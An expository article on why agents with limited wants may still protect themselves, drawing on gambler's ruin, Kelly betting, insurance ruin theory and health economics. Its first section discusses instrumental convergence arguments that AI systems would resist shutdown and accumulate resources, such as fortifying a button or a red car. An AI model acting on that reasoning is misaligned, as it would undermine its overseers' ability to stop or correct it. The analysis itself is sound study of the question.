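# Irreversible failure and precautionary self-preservation in agents that can be satisfied

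## What permanent failure changes for an agent that can be satisfied

Precautionary self-preservation is what an agent does to keep itself running, or to keep what it has, in case something goes wrong. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. A household that saves in case of job loss does this, as does a driver who refuels with a quarter of the tank left. The behaviour is more puzzling in an agent that wants only a limited amount, such as enough food for the day, a fixed income or a set number of finished products, than in one that always wants more and would gather resources anyway. Probability theory, economics, behavioural ecology and AI safety research all deal with versions of this puzzle, often in different terms.

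### Terms

Once a satiable agent has enough of what it wants, getting more adds no value. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about superintelligent AI, uses oxygen as an everyday example. A diver whose gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air to breathe do not stockpile canisters.

A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set standard and does not look for the best one, like a tenant who signs for the first flat below a certain rent. The aspiration level is the standard or amount that satisfies a satisficer or a satiable agent. An agent can be satiable without being a satisficer, or the reverse, because satiability concerns what it values and satisficing concerns how it chooses. For example, a retiree who needs a fixed income and has no use for more may still compare every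 pension on the market to find the one least likely to fail.

An absorbing state is one that an agent cannot leave. Examples are death, deletion, bankruptcy with no second start, and the last square in Snakes and Ladders. Ruin means entering an absorbing state in which the agent can gain nothing more. The last square in Snakes and Ladders is absorbing but not ruinous, because the player who reaches it has won. The ruin probability is the chance that an agent with a given level of reserves will ever be ruined, or will be ruined by a stated time. The safety margin is the amount of reserves above the level at which ruin occurs. For a household that nobody will lend to, it is whatever money is in the bank. Precautionary accumulation means gathering resources to lower the chance of failure, instead of consuming them. For a machine, a shutdown is a permanent stop and an interruption is a temporary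 one.

The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much an agent cares about the future. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a gain by this factor. A gain loses half its value after about seven periods of delay if the factor is 0.9, and after nearly 700 if it is 0.999.

### Why wanting little seems to mean needing little

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their builders counteract the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this claim into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of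 situations.

This reasoning does not require the agent to fear death. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that a machine built to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess once somebody switches it off. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. He pointed out that most people file tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

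The scope of the thesis is still disputed. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test it, assuming that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reads Gallow as accepting some convergent goals but not power-seeking. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power has at least some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by the power they give without knowing its final goals. The bias Gallow found is enough for the present question, though, because a safety margin only has to lower the chance of a bad outcome.

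A natural objection to the thesis is that an agent with modest wants will leave everyone else alone once it has enough. Bostrom considered the possibility that a superintelligence without rivals would acquire only the computing power it needed to run its own mind. Some practical proposals in AI safety start from a similar idea. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a case for training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that they value each additional unit less than the last. Such a system would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. In many circumstances, people could pay it not to rebel. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when they take little to satisfy, because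 refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one.

As an account of what an agent will consume, the reply is right. It leaves out what the agent stands to lose.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent gains 1 in each period it runs, however many resources it holds. It fails with probability *h* in each period, and its discount factor is *d*.

Suppose that failure is permanent. With probability 1 − *h* the agent gets through the current period and collects its 1. It then faces the same prospect again one period later, which counts for *d* times as much. Its total expected value *V* therefore satisfies *V* = (1 − *h*)(1 + *dV*), and solving for *V* gives

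*V* = (1 − *h*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*)).

Suppose instead that when the agent fails, it loses only that period's gain and starts the next period unaffected. It then expects 1 − *h* in every period, and the total is (1 − *h*)/(1 − *d*).

The table shows the value of cutting the failure chance from 1% to 0.1% per period under each assumption. The last column shows the largest share of its gain that the agent would give up each period for this reduction, if value rises in proportion to the gain up to the cap of 1.

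| Failure | Discount factor | Value at 1% | Value at 0.1% | Share of gain it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.999 | 90 | 500 | 82% |
| Costs one period | 0.999 | 990 | 999 | 0.9% |
| Permanent | 0.9 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 8.3% |
| Costs one period | 0.9 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 0.9% |

The patient agent facing permanent failure would give up four fifths of everything it gains for the safer arrangement, even though it never wants more than 1 per period. It would do so to get more periods. It can expect about a hundred at a failure chance of 1%, and about a thousand at 0.1%. If failure took away only a single period, the same agent would give up less than a hundredth of its gain.

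That last figure is 0.9% at either discount factor, but when failure is permanent, the agent's patience makes a large difference. In the formula, *d* appears only multiplied by 1 − *h*, so a chance of permanent failure has the same effect as discounting the future more steeply, and an agent that already discounts steeply loses little from a bit more discounting. With a factor of 0.9, a perfectly safe future is worth only 10, and the agent already has 9.1 of that at the higher risk. Permanence still makes it willing to give up about nine times as much to reduce the risk, but the amounts are small.

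Predators and prey face a similar difference in stakes. According to Wiktionary's entry for *life-dinner principle*, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs coined the phrase in 1979, after a fable of Aesop's in which the rabbit outruns the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for a meal. A fox that fails can hunt again. Dawkins and Krebs were writing about unequal pressures of natural selection on predator and prey, which don't require either animal to calculate anything.

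### Satiation in consumption and satiation in safety

An agent is satiated in consumption when more of what it wants would add no value in the current period. It is satiated in safety when no available reduction in its probability of ruin is worth what the agent would have to give up. The agent in the example is satiated in consumption after its first unit of gain, but at a 1% chance of failure it is still far from satiated in safety. The natural reply is to infer satiation in safety from satiation in consumption, but that inference fails whenever failure is permanent and the agent cares about a long future.

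Satiation in consumption can increase an agent's demand for safety. Suppose the agent receives 3 units of resources per period and can use only 1. An agent with an unlimited appetite would have to give up consumption to spend on protection, but the satiable agent has no other use for the remaining 2 units, so any protection they buy is worth having, however slight.

In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), the economists Hall and Jones study a closely related problem for people, which is how a society should divide its income between health care and ordinary consumption. In their basic model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of one year, and health spending raises life expectancy. The utility of a year rises with consumption but never passes a fixed ceiling, so a third car adds little to the year, while an extra year of life adds a full year's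 utility. The best ratio of health spending to consumption equals the elasticity of life expectancy (the percentage by which it rises when health spending rises by 1%) divided by the elasticity of a year's utility (the percentage by which it rises when consumption rises by 1%). As people grow richer, the second elasticity shrinks, and the share of income that should go to health grows.

The share of American spending that goes to health did grow, from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, and most of Hall and Jones's projections pass 30% by the middle of this century. On its own, the historical rise is weak evidence for the mechanism, since new medical technology and distortions from health insurance could also cause a rise. Hall and Jones reply that nobody has to use an expensive treatment merely because it exists, and that the share rose in virtually every advanced country, despite very different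 insurance systems. It is safer to apply the model's logic to other agents than to apply its numbers.

Adding a constant to everybody's utility changes decisions in Hall and Jones's model, though it changes none in most of economics. This is because Hall and Jones set the utility of being dead at zero, and what a person will pay for another year depends on how far a year of life lies above that zero. The agent in the worked example likewise gains 1 by running and 0 by being stopped. If it valued both equally, it would lose nothing by failing permanently and would have no reason to guard against it. An agent whose task is finished for good, with nothing left to maintain, is close to valuing them equally.

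### What decides the size of the margin

When a satiable agent has some reason to protect itself, how much protection it wants depends on what counts as ruin, how reserves change the probability of ruin, and what the agent gives up to hold them. Together, these factors determine whether the safety margin it wants is finite.

What counts as ruin is less obvious for software than for animals. Bostrom noted that a program able to copy itself has little reason to protect any particular machine or body. Losing one copy would be a minor setback, but a change to the program's goals could be ruinous even if every copy kept running, because nothing would then pursue the original goals. How much harm an interruption does also depends on how heavily the agent discounts the future. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that has to sit out 50 periods keeps only about 0.5% of the value of its future,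 so the interruption is nearly as bad for it as a permanent shutdown. With a factor of 0.999, it keeps about 95%.

Reserves lower the probability of ruin only when a shortage would cause it. A full tank keeps a driver from being stranded but doesn't prevent a collision. Hall and Jones allow for a limit of this kind, saying that if living past 100 were technically impossible, health spending would eventually stop rising, however rich people became. A reserve can also increase the danger, as when a hoard attracts thieves.

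Holding reserves can require an agent to give up other things, and acquiring them can put it at risk. Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would stop at a modest level of resources, largely because it could get more with little effort. Even if it cared only about one small region of space, he argued, it could use surplus resources for backup systems and ever stronger defences, and self-reproducing space probes would keep reducing the effort needed to acquire them. He added that agents without such technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may often find that expansion isn't worth the effort. If an attempt to seize resources destroys the agent, that is itself a permanent failure, so the risk-averse systems that Forethought describes would decline many attempts that carry this risk. The prospect of ruin therefore counts in favour of safe precautions that take little effort and against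 reckless ones.

Whether the agent wants a finite safety margin depends on how quickly the benefit of more safety shrinks relative to the value given up to get it. For the patient agent with permanent failure, cutting the failure risk from 1% to 0.1% adds about 410 to total value. A further tenfold cut, to 0.01%, adds about 409. The next two add 81 and 9, because total value cannot exceed 1,000. If each tenfold cut requires giving up 50 in value, the agent makes three cuts and stops. If cuts require giving up nothing, it never stops, because each one still adds something.

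Much of the disagreement about satiable AI systems is over which of these conditions would hold. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that wants only to keep a single button pressed. It builds fortresses and energy stores around the button, and uses the mass of another star to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point with a machine that wants only for a certain car to be red, and keeps fortifying the car so that nobody can ever paint it blue. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that wants to make a fixed number of paperclips, because it could remain unsure whether it had finished. All three arguments show that more protection has some value, but none shows that this value would outweigh a real disadvantage. Arbital also makes an exception for agents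 with bounded tasks whose goals penalise large effects on the world. These agents might well take only the minimum they need, though somebody would have to build them that way on purpose.

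## The gambler who must not go broke

In 1656 Blaise Pascal sent Pierre de Fermat a puzzle about two players who start with 12 tokens each and repeatedly throw three dice. Player A takes a token from player B when the dice total 14, and B takes one from A when they total 11. No other throw counts, and the game ends when one player has all 24 tokens. Pascal wanted to know each player's chance of winning. Three dice can total 14 in 15 ways and 11 in 27 ways, so A wins 5 of every 14 throws that count. *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise* (Pulskamp, 2009) calculates the odds against A as 9¹² to 5¹², or about 1,157 to 1.

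According to *Generalized Gambler's Ruin Problem* (2016), Pascal passed on his answer but not his method, and Fermat probably counted combinations of throws. The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens published the puzzle in 1657. *The Several Dimensional Gambler's Ruin Problem* (2016) explains that he got the credit because the letters that mention his source were not printed until 1888. Abraham de Moivre gave the general formula in 1712.

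The gambler's ruin problem is the simplest model of an agent that can lose everything. The agent's reserves rise and fall by chance, and once they reach zero, they stay there.

### The ruin formula

Suppose a gambler holds *x* units and bets one unit at a time. They win each bet with probability *p* and lose it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, finds the ruin probability, *R*(*x*), by considering only the next bet. After that bet the gambler holds either *x* + 1 or *x* − 1 units and faces the same problem again, so

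*R*(*x*) = *pR*(*x* + 1) + *qR*(*x* − 1).

Because *p* + *q* = 1, the left side is the same as *pR*(*x*) + *qR*(*x*). Substituting this and rearranging gives

*R*(*x*) − *R*(*x* + 1) = (*q*/*p*) × [*R*(*x* − 1) − *R*(*x*)].

Each side contains the drop in ruin probability from one more unit of reserves. Each further unit therefore lowers that probability *q*/*p* times as much as the unit before.

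Now suppose the gambler stops on reaching a target of *a* units. Ruin is certain at zero and impossible at the target, so *R*(0) = 1 and *R*(*a*) = 0, and the *a* reductions between them must add up to 1. Write *r* for *q*/*p*. The reductions are in the proportions 1, *r*, *r*² and so on, and by the usual formula for such a series, the first *x* of them make up a share (1 − *r*ˣ)/(1 − *r*ᵃ) of the total. This gives

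*R*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *r*ˣ)/(1 − *r*ᵃ).

If *p* is more than one half, *r* is less than 1, and *r*ᵃ shrinks towards zero as the target moves further away. For a gambler who never stops playing, the formula becomes

*R*(*x*) = (*q*/*p*)ˣ.

This result holds because a gambler with an advantage has a chance of *q*/*p* of ever falling one unit below their present level. To be ruined from *x* units, they must do so *x* times.

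A gambler can play forever and probably never go broke, because their reserves tend to grow and so nearly all the danger comes early. With *p* = 0.55, the gambler gains 0.1 units per bet on average. Someone who starts with 23 units and survives 1,000 bets will typically have around 123, and from there the chance of ever going broke is about 2 in 100 billion.

At *p* = 0.55, each additional unit of reserves multiplies the ruin probability by 9/11. Reserves of 23 units reduce the probability to 1%, and 35 units reduce it to 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction takes about 11.5 more units.

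### How much a permanent loss adds

We can use the formula to test whether an agent would want a much larger safety margin when ruin is permanent. Suppose each unit of reserves costs 0.01 to set aside before play begins, and ruin costs *L*. With *p* = 0.55, the gambler should choose the *x* that minimizes 0.01*x* + *L*(9/11)ˣ.

A loss of 1 could represent a gambler who misses one period's income and then starts again. A loss of 1,000 could represent one who can never start again, because a perfectly safe future was worth 1,000 to the patient agent in the earlier example.

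| Loss if ruined | Best reserve | Ruin probability | Cost of reserve | Expected loss from ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 4.9% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 26 | 0.54% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 38 | 0.049% | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 0.0054% | 0.49 | 0.05 |

When the loss is a thousand times greater, the best reserve is only a little more than three times as large. For a loss of a million, the best reserve is 84 units.

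The reserve grows this slowly because an extra unit is worth adding only while it lowers the expected loss by at least 0.01. If the loss from ruin becomes ten times as large, the gambler has to add about 11.5 more units, which cuts the ruin probability to a tenth of what it was. The best reserve therefore grows with the logarithm of the loss.

This is consistent with the earlier example, where the patient agent would give up 82% of its gains to make permanent failure less likely. That figure was the most the agent would give up for safety, while the table shows how much safety it needs. A gambler who has 15 units and stands to lose 1,000 has an expected loss of about 49 and would pay almost that much to avoid it, but the 34 extra units that nearly eliminate it cost only 0.34. When reserves are this effective, even an agent that dreads ruin soon has as much safety as it wants.

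How well a reserve protects the gambler depends heavily on the gambler's advantage. If *p* is 0.51 instead of 0.55, the gambler needs 116 units instead of 23 to keep the probability of ruin at 1%, and the best reserve against a loss of 1,000 rises from 49 to 207. Making the loss a thousand times greater raises the best reserve by much less.

Whelan (2025) found that, among favourable games with the same average return, those with larger winning payoffs carry a higher probability of ruin. For example, a one-unit bet that wins 10 units with probability 0.1, and otherwise loses, earns 0.1 units on average, the same as the even-money bet at *p* = 0.55. But the gambler needs about 237 units to keep the ruin probability at 1%, because the bankroll has to last through long losing streaks between wins.

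A gambler who misjudges the odds can also be much less safe than they think. Someone who holds 23 units because they believe *p* is 0.55 has a ruin probability of about 40% if *p* is really 0.51. If there is a 1% chance that they have no advantage, no reserve can bring their ruin probability below 1%, because a gambler without an advantage who never stops playing is certain to be ruined.

### Games without an advantage

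In a fair game, *p* is one half and *q*/*p* is 1, so every unit of reserves lowers the ruin probability by the same amount. A gambler who starts with *x* units and stops at *a* is ruined with probability 1 − *x*/*a*. This probability approaches 1 as *a* grows, so a gambler who never stops will eventually lose everything, whether they start with 10 units or 10 million.

Ruin can take a long time, though. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* shows that the expected number of bets before the gambler reaches either zero or the target is *x*(*a* − *x*). With one unit and a target of 100, the gambler can expect to make 99 bets, even though half of such gamblers go broke on the first one. Without a target, the expected number of bets is infinite. Reserves in a fair game can only delay ruin, so how much a gambler wants in reserve depends on how long they need to last.

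Suppose the gambler needs to last 10,000 rounds. Their total gain or loss has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 units, the square root of the number of rounds. To find the chance of ruin, imagine that gamblers who reach zero can borrow money and keep playing. From zero, they are equally likely to finish above or below it, so the chance of reaching zero at some point is about twice the chance of finishing below it. Keeping the chance of ruin to 1% therefore means keeping the chance of finishing below zero to 0.5%, which requires a reserve of about 2.58 standard deviations, or 258 units.

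Cutting the chance of ruin to 0.1% takes only a modestly larger stake, about 329 units. Playing for a million rounds at a 1% risk would take about 2,576 units, ten times as much for a hundred times as many rounds. With an advantage of *p* = 0.55, 23 units would have kept the risk to 1% no matter how many rounds were played.

If the gambler discounts the future by a factor of 0.999 per bet, the expected discounted loss from ruin in an endless fair game is *L* × 0.956ˣ. Reserves of 103 units cut it to 1% of *L*, and each further tenfold cut takes about 51 more. The best reserve again grows only with the logarithm of the loss. Ruin is still certain, but larger reserves tend to delay it, and a long enough delay is almost as good as safety to a gambler who discounts the future.

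### Losses with heavy tails

So far the gambler has lost at most one unit at a time. Actuaries, who must allow for much larger losses, often use the Cramér-Lundberg model, in which an insurer collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims of random size at random times. If very large claims are rare enough and premiums exceed average claims, the probability of ruin falls exponentially as reserves grow, as it does for the gambler with an advantage.

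This is no longer true when claims are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the chance of a claim larger than *y* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *y* grows. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) explains that the classical theory relies on an average that doesn't exist for such claims.

The Pareto distribution is a standard example. With an exponent of 2, the chance of a claim larger than *y* is 1/*y*², for any *y* of at least 1. Suppose an insurer collects 2.1 and pays one such claim each round. The average claim is 2, so the insurer earns 0.1 per round on average, as the gambler did at *p* = 0.55.

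The gambler goes broke through a long run of small losses, but in the heavy-tailed case, ruin from a large reserve typically comes from one huge loss while all the other rounds go much as usual, as *Efficient Simulation and Conditional Functional Limit Theorems for Ruinous Heavy-tailed Random Walks* (2010) describes. This makes the ruin probability easy to estimate. After *n* ordinary rounds, the insurer's reserves have grown from *x* to about *x* + 0.1*n*, and the chance that the next claim exceeds them is about 1/(*x* + 0.1*n*)². Summing these chances over all future rounds gives about 10/*x*.

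The insurer therefore needs about 1,000 units for a ruin probability of 1%, compared with the gambler's 23, and about 10,000 for 0.1%, compared with 35. Each tenfold cut in the ruin probability requires ten times the reserve for the insurer, but only a fixed number of extra units for the gambler.

Veraverbeke's theorem, set out in *A note on Veraverbeke's theorem* (2014), makes this kind of estimate precise for large reserves and a broad class of heavy-tailed losses. *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) cites a 1982 paper by Embrechts and Veraverbeke as earlier work on the subject, and mentions the lognormal distribution as a model of car insurance claims. The lognormal's tail is thinner than the Pareto's but still heavy, so the problem isn't limited to unusual catastrophes.

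Heavy tails also make a permanent loss matter more. If each unit of reserves still costs 0.01, the best reserve is now about the square root of 1,000*L*. For a loss of 1,000, that is about 1,000 units, compared with 49 for the gambler. For a loss of 100,000, it is about 10,000, compared with 72. So when a single event can wipe out almost any reserve, an agent that can't recover from ruin does want a far larger margin than one that can.

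The insurer would also have a strong reason to look for other kinds of protection. If it could pass on the part of every claim above a fixed limit without giving up its profit, its probability of ruin would again fall exponentially as its reserves grew. Limiting the largest possible loss could then protect it more than a huge reserve would.

### A gambler who needs a fixed sum

Some satiable agents facing ruin should take risks. Suppose a gambler has 50 units and needs 100, perhaps to pay a debt due tonight. Any smaller sum is useless to them, and they gain nothing from having more than 100. The only game available is American roulette, where a bet on red wins with probability 18/38.

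If the gambler stakes all 50 units on one spin, they succeed 47.4% of the time. If they bet one unit at a time until they have either 100 units or none, the ruin formula gives a success rate of only about 0.5%.

An argument based on Siegrist's exposition shows why small bets do so badly. The gambler loses 1/19 of every unit staked on average, so their expected final fortune is the 50 units they started with minus 1/19 of the total they expect to stake. Because they finish with either 100 units or nothing, their expected final fortune is also 100 times their chance of success. A single 50-unit bet loses about 2.6 units on average, which leaves 47.4 and means a 47.4% chance of success. According to Norton, a gambler who bets one unit at a time can expect to make about 940 bets. These lose about 49.5 units on average, which leaves 0.5 and means a chance of about 0.5%.

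Bold play means staking everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no strategy gives a better chance than bold play of reaching a fixed target when every bet is unfavourable. The table compares bold play with one-unit bets for a roulette player who needs 100 units. The last column shows the chance of success in a fair game, which no strategy can beat when the odds are unfavourable.

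| Starting amount | One-unit bets | Bold play | Fair game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.03% | 22.4% | 25% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 47.4% | 50% |
| 75 | 7.2% | 72.3% | 75% |

Someone who starts with 75 units and plays boldly first stakes only 25, because that is all they need. If they lose, they still have 50 units for another try.

When the odds favour the gambler, the advice is reversed. Random's *Optimal Strategies*, part of an online course in probability, proves that the smallest allowed bets are then best for reaching a target. At *p* = 0.55, a gambler who wants to double 50 units succeeds 55% of the time with one bet, and more than 99.99% of the time with one-unit bets. Halving the size of every bet has the same effect on the ruin probability as doubling the reserve, and what it costs is time. (A gambler who wants their money to grow as fast as possible should stake a fixed fraction of it, *p*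 − *q*, as Breiman showed.)

Bold play differs slightly from betting as much as possible, and it isn't the only optimal strategy. A gambler who has less than half the target can first play boldly for half of it, then stake that half on a last bet, with the same chance of reaching the target.

A limit on the size of bets can make bold play suboptimal. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, identified a range of limits for which this happens, and Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why. Suppose the target is 100, the limit is 30, and the gambler has 49. If they stake 30 and lose, they have 19 left, and three wins in a row would take them to 38, 68 and 98. If they stake 29 and lose, they have 20, and three wins would take them to 40, 70 and 100. When the chance of winning each bet is low enough, avoiding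 the need for a fourth win matters more than anything the extra unit could gain, so the gambler does better to stake 29 than the full 30.

Bold play is reasonable because the gambler's 50 units are worthless to them unless they become 100. If the 50 units had some value of their own, the gambler should walk away if that value were more than 47.4% of the target's value, since bold play has a 47.4% chance of reaching the target. Someone who already has 100 units has nothing to gain from playing and should always walk away. The same satiable agent can therefore be reckless below its aspiration level and cautious once it gets there. Starving animals may face a similar choice when a safe meal would be too small to keep them alive, and so may agents with limited liability.

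### A gambler who withdraws their winnings

The gambler with an advantage who never goes broke also never spends anything. Their probability of ruin stays low because every win goes back into the reserve to protect against future losses. But someone who gambles for a living has to take money out at some point.

In 1957 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti studied this problem in the case of an insurance company that pays dividends to its owners. He wanted to make the theory of ruin more realistic, according to *Convexity and smoothness of scale functions and de Finetti's control problem* (2008). The company in his model tries to maximise the expected total of its discounted dividends up to the moment of ruin, rather than minimise its probability of ruin.

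De Finetti proved that if a company's reserves rise or fall by one unit at a time, a barrier strategy is best. Under this strategy, the company pays out any reserves above a certain level, the barrier, and keeps the rest. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (Loeffen, 2008) gives the general form of the problem and a way to calculate the barrier.

This policy makes eventual ruin certain. Because the reserves can never rise above the barrier, the chance that a run of losses will use them all up never falls below a fixed minimum, however long the company has survived. Over an endless series of bets, such a run is bound to happen.

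The table applies de Finetti's problem to the gambler with *p* = 0.55, who bets one unit at a time and can leave with their money whenever they like. The last column shows how long they can expect to last if they start at the barrier.

| Discount factor per bet | Barrier | Average number of bets before ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | none |
| 0.99 | 7 | about 100 |
| 0.999 | 28 | about 15,000 |
| 0.9999 | 52 | about 1.9 million |

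With a discount factor of 0.9, the gambler should take all their money and leave at once, even though the game is in their favour. If they bet one unit, they can expect to have 1.1 units one period later, which is worth only 0.99 to them now, less than the unit they started with.

A more patient gambler holds a reserve, but it is surprisingly small, at 28 units for a discount factor of 0.999. If they never withdrew anything, a reserve of 28 would give them a ruin probability of about 0.4%. Because they withdraw everything above it, they are certain to be ruined, on average after about 15,000 bets. By then a unit is worth less than a millionth of what it is worth today, so there is little point in giving up money now to last even longer. As the discount factor approaches 1, the reserve grows slowly but without limit, by a little over 20 units each time the gap between the discount factor and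 1 shrinks tenfold.

Loeffen discusses an insurer, first studied by Azcue and Muler, for which a single barrier isn't the best policy. In such cases, the best policy may be to pay out all reserves when they are low but keep them when they are somewhat higher, because a company with low reserves has too little chance of building them up to a healthy level. When Loeffen added enough random variation to the insurer's income, a single barrier became optimal again.

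Loeffen also proved that a single barrier is optimal for a wide class of claim distributions, including some Pareto distributions. The barrier is finite, so an insurer that discounts its dividends stops accumulating reserves once it reaches the barrier, even when very large losses are possible. Heavy tails can mean that an agent would need enormous reserves to be safe, but they don't oblige the agent to build them.

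The owners of de Finetti's company value every dividend equally, so their appetite is unlimited. Whether a satiable gambler would behave differently depends on how little they need. A gambler who starts at or below the barrier never withdraws more than one unit after a bet, so someone who had no use for more than one unit per bet would choose the same barrier and accept the same certain ruin. But suppose the gambler needs only 0.05 units per bet. The game earns 0.1 on average, and they have no reason to withdraw the surplus. It stays in the reserve, which tends to keep growing, so ruin is no longer certain.

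## The bettor who wants growth and the investor who needs a fixed income

The gambler who leaves a surplus in the reserve becomes safer over time because they keep betting one unit at a time. With 1,000 units they could bet far more, and their money would grow much faster. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out what fraction of a growing fortune to bet.

### Kelly's rule

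Kelly imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while bets are still open. If the results are always right, the gambler should bet everything on each game and double their money every time. If some are wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average fortune, but the first wrong result leaves the gambler with nothing. If each bet has a 0.55 chance of winning, the average fortune after 100 bets is about 13,800 times the starting amount, but the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 10²⁶.

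Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction *f* of whatever they hold. At even money, a win multiplies their fortune by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over a long series they win a share *p* of their bets, so their fortune grows at a rate per bet of

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. As *f* rises, the first term grows at the rate *p*/(1 + *f*) and the second falls at the rate *q*/(1 − *f*). The two rates are equal when *f* = *p* − *q*, so that is the best fraction. At *p* = 0.55 it is 10%, and the gambler's money grows by about 0.5% per bet, which doubles it roughly every 138 bets.

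The table shows what happens to a starting fortune of 1 at different stakes. A typical gambler wins 550 of 1,000 bets.

| Stake | Growth per bet | Typical fortune after 1,000 bets | Average fortune after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | 43 | 147 |
| 10% | 0.50% | 150 | 21,000 |
| 20% | −0.01% | 0.87 | 400 million |
| 30% | −1.6% | 0.0000001 | 7 trillion |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few extremely lucky gamblers end up with nearly all the money. The typical gambler's growth rate falls as the stake rises above 10%, and is about zero at 20%. A 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 96% of the original sum, and at that stake the extra wins don't quite make up for this loss. Anyone who keeps staking more than about 19.9% will eventually lose nearly all their money, even though every bet is in their favour. Breiman credited Dubins and Savage with noticing this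 critical fraction.

Breiman also proved that Kelly's rule is close to the fastest way to reach a large target. At *p* = 0.55, multiplying a fortune by 100 takes about 920 bets on average with a 10% stake and about 1,230 with a 5% stake. A satiable agent that needs a large sum soon could therefore bet like Kelly's gambler until it has the money, and then stop. A tight deadline can require larger stakes. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (2006) gives the example of a gambler who must turn 1 unit into 1,024 in ten bets and so has to stake everything each time. At *p* = 0.55, this works about once in 400 attempts.

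### How zero limits the stake

Maximising the growth rate amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of wealth is an equally large loss, so falling from 100 units to 50 is as bad as falling from 2 to 1. Reaching zero would take infinitely many halvings, so losing everything is infinitely bad. An agent that values money this way will refuse any bet that could leave it with nothing, however small the chance of that and however large the prize.

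The bettor who wants growth can never be satisfied, because logarithmic utility has no upper bound. Doubling a billion units is worth as much to this agent as doubling one. A satiable agent can also be reluctant to stake everything, but at some point it stops wanting more.

Kelly chose the logarithm for his rule because logarithms of successive gains add up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. His choice did not depend on how much the gambler values money. To show when the rule fails, he described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This man should bet the whole dollar every week on whatever pays best on average, because he will have another dollar the next week even if he loses.

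With the same coin at *p* = 0.55, one gambler stakes a tenth of his available money and the other stakes all of it. The first can permanently lose his ability to bet, while the second gets it back every Monday. Permanent failure differs from failure that lasts one period in the same way.

The permanence of losing everything doesn't make every agent cautious, however. Someone who values each unit equally and wants the highest average fortune after 100 bets should still stake everything each time, even though the odds against keeping any of it are 10²⁶ to 1. Being unable to recover from zero reduces the stake only if the value the agent places on a fortune grows less than proportionally with its size. A satiable agent meets that condition once the possible winnings far exceed what it needs.

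### Large losses short of zero

A gambler who always stakes a fraction of their money never reaches zero, but they can come close. Thorp gives a formula for the chance that a fortune will ever fall to a fraction *x* of its starting value. If the gambler stakes *c* times the Kelly fraction, with *c* between 0 and 2, the chance is approximately

*x* raised to the power (2/*c* − 1).

This is a continuous approximation, which treats the bets as very small and very frequent. With the full Kelly stake, *c* is 1 and the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever falling to half is 50%. With half the Kelly stake, the exponent is 3, so the chance is one half cubed, or 12.5%. Halving the stake reduces the chance of worse losses by a larger factor. The chance of ever falling to a tenth is 10% at full Kelly and 0.1% at half Kelly. Thorp notes that earlier versions of his chapter had the exponent wrong by a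 factor of 2.

The formula comes from applying the ruin formula to the logarithm of wealth. Its exponent is proportional to the growth rate divided by the variance, which measures how widely results vary. Halving the stake cuts the variance to a quarter but keeps three quarters of the growth, so the exponent triples. Thorp reports that most blackjack players and investors he knew of strongly preferred to stake about half the Kelly fraction and accept slower growth.

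A minimum bet makes complete ruin possible again. Suppose a full Kelly gambler with *p* = 0.55 starts with 1,000 units and can't bet less than 1. They have about a 1% chance of falling to 10 units, where the Kelly bet, a tenth of their money, equals the minimum. From there they go broke about a quarter of the time, so their overall chance of ruin is about 1 in 400. Betting one unit at a time from the start would have made it less than 1 in 10⁸⁰.

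Half Kelly also protects gamblers who overrate their advantage. If *p* is really 0.525, a gambler who believes it is 0.55 will have almost no growth with a 10% stake, while a 5% stake happens to maximize growth. Staking too little reduces growth, but staking too much can eliminate it and make the swings larger.

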